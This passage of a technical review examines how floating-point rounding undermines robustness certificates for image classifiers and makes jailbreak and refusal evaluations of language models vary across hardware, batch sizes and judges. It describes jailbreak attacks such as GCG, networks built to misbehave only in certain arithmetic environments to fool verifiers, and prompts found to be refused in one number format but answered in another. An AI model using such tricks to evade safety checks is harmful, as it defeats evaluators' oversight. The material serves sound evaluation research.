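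Their results for neural networks come from the weak test only. They moved each image in small steps until its label changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never do so, since an adversarial image at that distance is already known. A mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%, on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 neurons in its hidden layer. On a similar network with only positive weights and biases in its hidden layers, it wrongly certified 60.76%. β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with a search over subproblems, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron.

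The 15.83% figure is the best evidence that certificates can fail on an ordinary network and unaltered images. But Jin and colleagues set each image's radius to match its distance from a known adversarial image. If they had used the same radius for every image, few would have been so close to the boundary between robust and non-robust.

### False certificates from randomised smoothing

Floating-point rounding can make randomised smoothing overstate a certified radius by much more than a rounding error. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that takes a single number and checks whether subtracting 210/255 and adding it back returns the original number. The answer is practically always yes for noisy copies of 210/255, but only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. Smoothing therefore certifies the label at 210/255 out to a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the tighter confidence limit that evaluators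 normally use, even though the label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The failure occurs because adding noise to 210/255 in floating point can produce only some of the representable numbers. Other starting values produce partly different sets, so a classifier can tell which starting value a noisy number came from.

With many pixels, the overlap on which the proof relies almost disappears. Voráček and Hein found that, for most pixel values, a shift of at most two levels leaves a probability below 0.99 that a noisy copy of one value could also be a noisy copy of the other. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image behave this way, a noisy copy of the whole image could have come from the shifted image with a probability of at most

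0.99^1,536 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Among 100,000 noisy copies, the expected number that could have come from both images is only 0.02.

They used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Its certified robust accuracy at radius 3 was 100% on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

Their remedy applies to inputs on a grid, such as 8-bit images. It rounds each noisy value to a whole pixel level before passing it to the network. Each rounded value can take only a limited number of levels, and the program can calculate their probabilities to any precision. The program then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding level instead of adding floating-point noise. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the probability that even one value is wrong is below 4 × 10⁻⁶. On the example with 210/255, the method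 correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

The method adds almost no computing time if the evaluator reuses the same noise for every image. The table gives the time per image on a V100 GPU, with 100,000 noisy copies for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Standard | Sound, shared noise | Sound, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

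Inputs that are not on a grid need an extra step. The evaluator can round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded input and subtract the rounding distance from the radius. For 3,072 values and a step of 0.001, this distance is at most √3,072 × 0.0005 = 0.028. (Voráček and Hein give 0.055, which is twice the result of their own formula.)

Rounding inside the base network needs no separate treatment, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, even a random one. The certificate therefore covers the network as computed in the environment that produced the samples. A second GPU runs a slightly different base network with its own value of p, so a strict evaluator would have to sample again on that GPU. The theorem also requires the base network's output to depend only on its input and on independent randomness. Kernels that are not batch-invariant violate this condition,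 though probably with little effect on p.

Jin and colleagues also reported a successful attack on randomised smoothing, but this evidence is weak. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They object that the attack tries many candidates and judges each by a majority vote over randomly noised copies, so some candidates will appear to succeed by luck. The published numbers support the objection. With σ = 7, the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per vote to 4.79% with 10,000, although more copies normally allow a larger certified radius, which should make a real violation easier to find.

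### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had tended to treat as one. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give in its environment. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic ensures only theoretical soundness, because the deployed network still rounds.

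They show the difference with a simple sum. Take 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in FP32. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets 2, and then exactly 2²⁴ + 2. No step needs rounding, so the lower and upper limits are both 2²⁴ + 2. A deployed network that starts with 2²⁴ gets

(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴ + 1 = 2²⁴,

because each addition of 1 rounds back down. The verifier's interval contains the exact sum but not the deployed network's result.

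Their propositions generalise the example:

- Interval arithmetic always contains the exact result. It also contains the floating-point result for the order of addition that the verifier itself follows.
- If the environment allows every order, there are inputs and verifier orders for which the interval leaves out a possible result.
- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result. For 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, that order gives 2²⁴ + 6, while the reverse order gives 2²⁴ + 4.
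- The extra rounding allowance that some verifiers add to their intervals does not remove the problem. With nine ones and 2²⁴, the lower limit can still lie above a possible result.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST network so that it misclassified nearly everything in some environments and behaved normally in others. One version had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and a second had the opposite pattern. The behaviour of three more depended on the order of addition. They ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. A set-up passed only if it certified none of them.

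| Network responds to | Environments in which it failed | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

For the first order-dependent network, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 in PyTorch on a GPU raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The hardest version behaved normally in all eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch it, because it is hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

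The number-format result is the most serious in practice, because people verify networks in 64-bit arithmetic and then deploy them in 32-bit. This failure is also the easiest to avoid, because the verifier can use the deployed network's format and the certificate can state which format was used.

### Do certificates fail on ordinary networks?

These failures matter if the supplier of a network gains from a false certificate, even though researchers had to build them on purpose. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers detected the laboratory test and lowered emissions only then. A company could likewise submit a network that behaves differently on a known test set.

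For a network that nobody has tampered with, the objection is much stronger. Voráček and Hein compared their sound method with standard smoothing on existing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found no substantial difference. With 100,000 noisy copies, certified robust accuracy differed by at most two images in 500. With 10,000 copies, the largest difference on CIFAR-10 was five in 500. The differences went in both directions, as expected from fresh random noise.

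None of the demonstrations above shows a false certificate for an unaltered test image at a standard budget on an ordinary network. Such errors may still occur. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that the verifiers MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks.

The earlier 2d argument gives a rough idea of how many certificates are at risk. If the deployed logits differ from the exact ones by at most d everywhere in the region, a certificate is safe when the verifier's lower limit for the margin is above 2d (assuming the limit itself is correct). Suppose that these limits are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 for 1,000 of 10,000 images, as in the earlier illustration. The number of certificates with a limit between 0 and 2d is then 2,000 × d:

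| Arithmetic | Assumed d | Certificates at risk |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, small deviation | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| FP32, large deviation | 0.0045 | 9 |
| TF32 or FP16 | 0.05 | 100 |

A certificate at risk may still be true, because the lower limit may be too cautious and the rounding errors would have to point in the worst direction at the worst input to make it false. But d must hold for every input in the region, which measuring a few images cannot establish.

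The variation between training seeds provides a baseline for judging these numbers. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained a small network on MNIST ten times with different random seeds, stopping each run when test accuracy passed 99.4%. They then tested 100 images per network with α,β-CROWN, which won an annual competition for neural-network verifiers from 2021 to 2025. At a perturbation budget of 0.007, certified robust accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. For detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 11.8 points.

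Even the 100 certificates in the last row of the table amount to only one point. Le and Cao also list 11 papers that claim improvements of between 2.04 and 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals. In a comparison of two training methods, a single lucky seed is therefore a much greater danger than rounding.

The comparison with variation between seeds has limits. Le and Cao used one architecture and few seeds. They also trained with an ordinary loss, and networks trained to be certifiable may vary less. At the budgets they chose, certified robust accuracy falls steeply (from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008), so small differences between networks have a large effect. A certificate is also a claim about one particular network, so a false one is still a failure, however much results vary between seeds.

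### What a sound certificate costs

The simplest repair is to subtract a small constant from every certified radius, but no single constant is always large enough. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 × 10⁹ whose certified radius was off by about 1,000. Errors are far smaller for ordinary pixel values, but a guarantee still requires a bound derived from the network and its inputs.

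Outward rounding provides such a bound. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that 1/3, for example, becomes the interval between the two nearest floating-point numbers. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under both tests. They did not try it on neural networks. Jia and Rinard point out that a complete verifier must also round outward in every calculation that sets up the mixed-integer program. They consider this more feasible than solving the program in exact arithmetic. An exact solution would certify only a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they know of no deep-learning library that offers this.

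A verifier that uses outward rounding still has to match the arithmetic of the deployed network. It is practically sound if it uses the same order of addition, number format and rounding rule as a deterministic deployment. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result over all orders of addition is NP-hard, and they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

For a plain sum, however, a verifier can use the standard error bound mentioned earlier instead of the exact lowest result. This bound (the number of terms times the relative error of one operation times the sum of the absolute values) holds for every order of addition. With 1, 1 and 2²⁴ it gives about 3, which is enough to include the missing result, but the resulting limits are looser. For 1,000 terms, the allowance is 0.006% of the sum of absolute values in FP32, but 49% if the additions themselves run in FP16, and it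 grows from layer to layer. Winograd's algorithm would need a separate analysis because it does not compute a plain sum.

Another approach is to verify the exact program, including its number formats and order of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether general software verifiers can do this. They wrote 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property known to be true or false. One example is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In FP32, it falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.0000029.

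On average, eight verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Published certificates come from specialised neural-network verifiers, not these tools, so the 3% does not measure how often those certificates fail. But Manino and colleagues found that the tools could not reliably check more than a single layer, so modelling the exact program is not yet practical.

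Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact in any order unless the total exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard describe a variant that runs on floating-point hardware. All activations are multiples of a step s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, so the exact result of each layer is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on every machine. This works because the exact value always lies in the middle of its grid cell, whereas an ordinary logit can lie next to the edge.

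The drawback is that the network has to use coarse weights and activations. Sound and complete verifiers exist for binarised networks, the most extreme case, but Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for real-valued ones.

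## Jailbreak success rates under low precision and changing batch sizes

An image classifier computes one set of logits for each input, so a rounding error can change at most one label. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If rounding changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too, so the same model can refuse a request on one machine and comply with it on another.

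### How evaluators score a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Evaluators start with a set of harmful requests and use an attack to rewrite each one or add text to it. The target model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge is often another language model, but it can also be a person or a program that looks for refusal phrases.

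Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this into symbols. If P is the request, τ the attack's change to it, L the target model and J the judge, the attack succeeds when

J(L(τ(P)), P) = 1.

The answer also depends on how L is configured, including its system prompt, temperature, maximum answer length, number format and batch size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests eight attacks on three models, concludes that an attack success rate reflects the judging method, the attack's settings and the target's configuration together.

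The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, just as the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs on a GPU. Suppose two models both have a one-shot success rate of 10%. On the first, every request succeeds 10% of the time, while on the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. With ten tries per request, the first model's rate rises to 65% and the second's stays at 10%.

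Safety test sets are much smaller than CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common ones contain 100 to 500 requests. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

### How one near-tie changes the whole answer

At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If evaluators set the temperature to zero, the model uses greedy decoding and takes the token with the largest logit. At higher temperatures, it divides the logits by the temperature, turns them into probabilities and samples a token according to those probabilities.

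*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of two greedy runs of the same model diverging at one token. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit gap in the first run was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to close the gap.

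After the first differing token, the two runs continue from different text, so their logits can differ by far more than a rounding error. Longer answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. If rounding changes the chosen token once in 10,000 steps on average, two set-ups produce different text for 2.5% of answers with 256 tokens, 59% of answers with 9,000 tokens and 96% of answers with 32,768 tokens.

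Most of these changes should not affect a safety score. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, and a token that changes later often alters only the wording. But Beyer and colleagues note that a model can begin to comply and then return to a safe answer. Rounding also has more chances to affect the decision of a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it accepts or refuses the request.

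### Accuracy and answer length across 12 set-ups

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32, using the same 12 set-ups for each precision. The set-ups combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups under greedy decoding, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

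| Model | AIME'24: bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

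The abstract's "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is the 9.15 in the first row. This is a standard deviation, so the best and worst set-ups must be at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

The abstract also mentions a difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length, which is the standard deviation of the length across set-ups for each problem, averaged over the AIME'24 problems. The ordinary models' answers to the same problems varied by about 120 to 210 tokens.

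FP32 removed most of the variation. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In bfloat16, the probabilities of the chosen tokens tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as running it in bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the matrix multiplication that uses it. All the arithmetic runs in FP32, but memory use is 34% lower than with full FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with LayerCast. The order of addition still affects the result, but the errors are so small that they rarely decide a near-tie.

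None of these benchmarks measures refusals or jailbreaks. Attack success rates should also be sensitive to rounding, because the model generates tokens in the same way, but this is an inference. The size of the effect could be quite different, since a refusal often depends on a few early tokens, while a mathematical answer depends on thousands.

### Direct measurements on refusals and attacks

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the arithmetic. In the first experiment, Kadadekar sent the same prompts to three small models at different batch sizes, with greedy decoding. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and answers to ordinary test questions in 0.14%. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the changed cases by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring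 errors, such as the automatic scorer misreading a reworded refusal. This lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. These figures come from automatic scoring, so they may be too high for the same reason. Labels changed from compliance to refusal in 159 cases and from refusal to compliance in 81, so the changes partly cancel out in a total score.

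Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the score had changed before. With the standard software, 22 labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which make an answer independent of the batch, neither the labels nor the text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 changes. However, the test covered only these preselected cases and models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and it replayed fixed prompts without searching for new attacks.

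*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found more variation without deliberately changing the set-up. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each at temperature zero, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests got more than one label. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of requests, but its label changed on 9.2%, which supports the idea that most token changes affect only the wording.

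Larsen suspects floating-point effects in batched inference but did not use deterministic settings, and the judge was inconsistent. Both problems could help explain why these rates are so much higher than Kadadekar's hand-checked 0.16%. Using three labels instead of two also makes a label change more likely.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with twelve jailbreak attacks, warns that results may vary slightly across hardware even when every random seed is fixed. One reason is that rounding can make numerical results depend on the batch size. The other, which is unrelated to rounding, is that some chat templates (the text that a program places around a prompt) insert changing details such as the current date.

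Software errors can also be mistaken for rounding effects. When the toolbox's developers generated 256-token answers from Llama 3.1 8B in batches, the usual code reproduced the model's one-at-a-time answers only 19% of the time. Their own code for batches of prompts with different lengths raised this to 71%. They say the original differences were much larger than numerical precision would explain.

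Rerunning the attack's search adds another source of variation. GCG, a common automated attack, runs the model forward 256,000 times per request by default, according to Beyer and colleagues. It repeatedly keeps the candidate prompt with the best score, so a near-tie between two candidates can send the search in a different direction. No published test seems to compare full attack success rates while changing only the GPU or the floating-point format.

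Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for prompts that a model refuses in one 16-bit format and answers in the other. The searches succeeded 68% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Like the images built to make two libraries disagree, these prompts show that the two versions of a model can disagree, but the success rate does not measure how often ordinary jailbreaks would change label.

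### Arithmetic, quantised weights and sampling

Different weights or random token sampling can also change a score, but neither is a rounding effect of the kind described so far.

- **Different arithmetic, same weights:** a new GPU, batch size or computing format changes the rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, the answers would be identical.
- **Quantised weights:** storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits changes the weights themselves. The result is a different network, which would give different answers even in exact arithmetic.
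- **Sampling:** at a non-zero temperature, the model can give different answers on a machine that computes every logit identically, simply because the random draws differ.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured how quantised weights affect answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The table compares its results with those of Kadadekar and Larsen. Larsen's figures are recalculated as the average share of answers whose label differs from the most common label for the same request.

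| Change | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Kadadekar, three models, hand-checked | 0.16% of labels changed |
| Batch size | Kadadekar, 15 models, automatic scoring | 0–2.39% of labels changed |
| Nothing deliberate, temperature 0 | Larsen, four models | 1.4–3.3% of answers off the usual label |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | Larsen, four models | 3.6–7.4% of answers off the usual label |
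| 8-bit weights | Agnihotri and colleagues, 4B and 1.7B models | compliance rate −1.3 and +3.1 points |
| 4-bit weights (INT4) | Agnihotri and colleagues, 4B and 1.7B models | compliance rate +4.3 and +20.9 points |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because they give net changes in a score, in which individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Even so, 4-bit weights clearly had the largest effect on the smallest model.

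A loss of safety probably doesn't explain all of that effect. With 4-bit weights, Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the 1.7B model's answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% in bfloat16. A judge may count a rambling answer as compliance because it contains no refusal. On the 4B model, compliance rose by 13 requests out of 300, from 14.67% to 19.00%. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

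Quantisation does not always make a model less safe. AWQ, another way of quantising weights, lowered the 4B model's compliance rate by 3.7 points. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gives results for three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The share of safe answers fell by less than one point for each model, less than the reported standard deviations of about 1.5 to 3.8 points.

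Beyer and colleagues tested GCG against a quantised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same chat template and token filter, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests in bfloat16 and 71% with 8-bit weights. They report a 14% drop, but that compares the 8-bit result with an 85% rate from a run with a different chat template. Changing the template alone therefore affected the success rate more than quantisation did. Removing the system message lowered the rate to 47%.

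Comparisons of serving software can combine several of these changes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that 27.37% of one reasoning model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed between the Transformers library and Ollama, a program for running models locally. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that Ollama also requires the weights in a different file format, and that the conversion can change them. A difference between the two programs' answers may therefore come partly from the weights.

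### Variation in the judge

A language model used as a judge can assign nearly equal probabilities to "harmful" and "safe". Rounding in the judge can then change the verdict even when the answer is identical. Rounding in the target model can also change the verdict by slightly changing the answer that the judge reads.

Larsen tested the judge's consistency on requests for which a model had given exactly the same answer five times. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its labels probably varied mainly because of sampling, since it ran at a temperature of 1.

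Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent, but some still change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on a cloud service, and between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three newer models mark the same exam answers repeatedly at temperature zero. Self-agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

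Ayyagari's judges compared the general quality of answers, so their rates may not apply to safety verdicts. Ayyagari also did not isolate the cause. A cloud provider can change the hardware or the batch between requests, and a customer cannot see this.

Random changes in verdicts largely cancel in an average. If 15 of 300 verdicts (5%) change at random, the total typically moves by √15, or about four answers (1.3 points). Switching to a different judge can change the score much more. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for specific attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4B model in bfloat16 had a compliance rate of 14.67% under one judge and 35.92% under another, though the second figure came from a separate test on a different selection of SORRY-Bench requests.

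When one success is enough to count a request as broken, the judge's false positives accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as successful attacks and the attacker gets 100 independent tries per request, about 63% of requests will count as broken even if the model refuses every time. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking successes by hand, especially for attacks with many tries.

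### Reporting many samples instead of one greedy answer

A small change in the logits changes the token probabilities only slightly, but it can change which token greedy decoding picks. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the probability of "know" fell from 49.75% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding went from always picking that word to never picking it. Sampling would pick it only about three fewer times in 100 draws. An average over many sampled answers is therefore less sensitive to rounding than a single greedy answer.

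Yuan and colleagues' results support this. For the reasoning model in the first row of their table, the standard deviation on AIME'24 in bfloat16 was 9.15 points with greedy decoding, 1.72 with 16 samples per problem and 0.37 with 64. (The greedy tests covered 12 set-ups and the sampled tests covered six.) With 64 samples, the standard deviation was higher in FP32, at 0.74 points, so the remaining variation is probably ordinary sampling noise. If p is the chance of solving a problem and p(1 − p) averages 0.1, 64 samples on each of 30 problems would give a standard error of √(0.1/1,920), or 0.72 points.

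Beyer and colleagues also object to greedy decoding because chatbots normally sample their answers. A model can refuse a request under greedy decoding and still comply in some real conversations. Larsen found 454 model-request pairs with at least one fully compliant answer among 20. For half of these pairs, a user would need two tries or fewer on average to get a fully compliant answer.

Reporting only the average success rate would still hide how successes are distributed across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures and found that the average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures. But the success rates of individual requests varied much more as the temperature rose. Publishing the rate for each request lets readers estimate how often an attacker with several tries would succeed.

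Drawing more answers per request does not make up for testing few requests. If success rates across requests have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a test with 100 requests has a standard error of at least 3 points, whether evaluators draw ten answers per request or a thousand.

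## What a bit-exact rerun guarantees and what it does not

Averaging over many answers makes a score less sensitive to rounding, but some variation remains. A bit-exact rerun removes this variation because it performs the same operations in the same order and returns the same number to the last bit. Engineers can now do this for language models on one type of GPU, and researchers have reproduced part of the same arithmetic on other hardware. But an exact rerun repeats every mistake in the original evaluation, such as an attack that was too weak to find the adversarial inputs.

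### Framework settings and their gaps

Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch have settings that request deterministic results. Depending on the operation, these settings replace atomic additions with sums in a fixed order, or stop the software from timing several algorithms and picking the fastest. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) point out in *EigenAI* that the settings cover only some operations. The settings also do not fix the batch size, and when Srivastava and colleagues used them to train the same network on three types of GPU, the results still differed between types.

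Repeated runs on one machine are often bit-identical even without determinism settings. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models from several developers with unmodified software and no such settings. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same, except for some models with integer-quantised weights. In one quantised format, Qwen 3 8B gave the same results every time with one kernel but varying results with another, whose source code contained atomic additions.

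These tests covered only forward passes. Gradient attacks on transformers can still vary between runs because attention layers use atomic additions in the backward pass. Cankaya notes that FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of attention for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation), has an option that fixes the order of these additions. Some normalisation kernels also use atomic additions, but only to compute weight gradients, which an attack on the input does not need. An evaluator can check for this variation by running the attack twice and comparing the saved inputs bit by bit.

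### Batch-invariant kernels

A server that answers many users groups their requests, so the batch size depends on how busy it is. Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on outputs by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

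In a transformer, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention need new kernels because they add up many numbers. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention is harder. When a model generates text, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and the kernel divides this long sum among the GPU's cores. An ordinary kernel sets the number of parts to keep the cores busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and into a different number under another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of each part instead. With a length of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

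Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. That last run still took 62% longer than the standard software, but the engineers had put little effort into speed. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims that the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models add minimal overhead.

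With these kernels, evaluators don't need to record the batch size, but they still have to record the GPU and the software versions, because either can change the result. The 1,000 identical answers all came from a single prompt on one model.

Without them, it may be enough to record the shape of each batch. In Cankaya's experiments, the result for the first input in a batch never depended on the content of the other inputs, but it often depended on how many there were. Thinking Machines Lab notes that most matrix-multiplication kernels also give an input the same result at any position in the batch. When AutoAttack removes broken images from its queue, a later image that changes position in a batch of the same size should therefore keep its logits, even if its random starting point changes.

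### One GPU model for everyone

Alves and colleagues describe a commercial service that lets outsiders check a language model's answers by recomputing them. It requires everyone to use the same GPU model. Each request records a hash of the complete software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the decoding rule and the random seed. A hash is a short code that changes if any bit of the data changes. Operators must also turn on error-correcting memory, because faulty memory caused differences during testing.

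The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed each prompt together with its logits and tokens. All hashes matched across 10,000 runs. The results also stayed the same when other programs shared the GPU and when the batch size varied by 20%. The deterministic kernels increased response time by about 1.8%.

These are the company's own figures. A 20% change is also a mild test of batch invariance, because Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical bits even with ordinary kernels.

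The policy also depends on what counts as the same GPU. Cankaya compared seven NVIDIA products running a 7-billion-parameter model in FP16. Two versions of the A100 agreed exactly, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A40 did not match the A100, though both are from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so evaluators should record the exact product rather than the generation. Library versions can also affect results. On an A100, versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, gave identical results, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

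### The same bits on different hardware

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of each addition and multiplication. Two processors therefore get the same bits if they perform the same basic operations in the same order. A software library could prescribe that order for every sum, and evaluators would then need to record only the program and the library version.

Such a library could not use tensor cores, the GPU units built for matrix multiplication, because the order in which they add numbers is fixed in the chip and differs between generations. It would also need its own exponential and square root functions. Cankaya found that the fast versions built into NVIDIA's chips differed from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last place. The compiler can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which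 rounds once instead of twice.

Giving up tensor cores can slow computation considerably. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) say in *Hawkeye* that tensor cores on the A100 and H100 are at least ten times faster than the general-purpose cores for some calculations. Citing a 2025 paper by Arun and co-authors, they add that disabling the hardware features responsible for the differences guarantees reproducibility but often slows the computation significantly.

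Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU keep its own order of addition and correct the differences afterwards. Both machines compute in FP64 and round to FP32 after each step, such as a convolution. This usually erases the difference between them, but not when their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For values near a boundary, the first machine records whether it rounded up or down, and the second copies that direction. The first machine records no direction for values very close to an FP32 number, because the second machine's result may lie just on the other side of that number, and copying the direction would then round it to the wrong neighbour.

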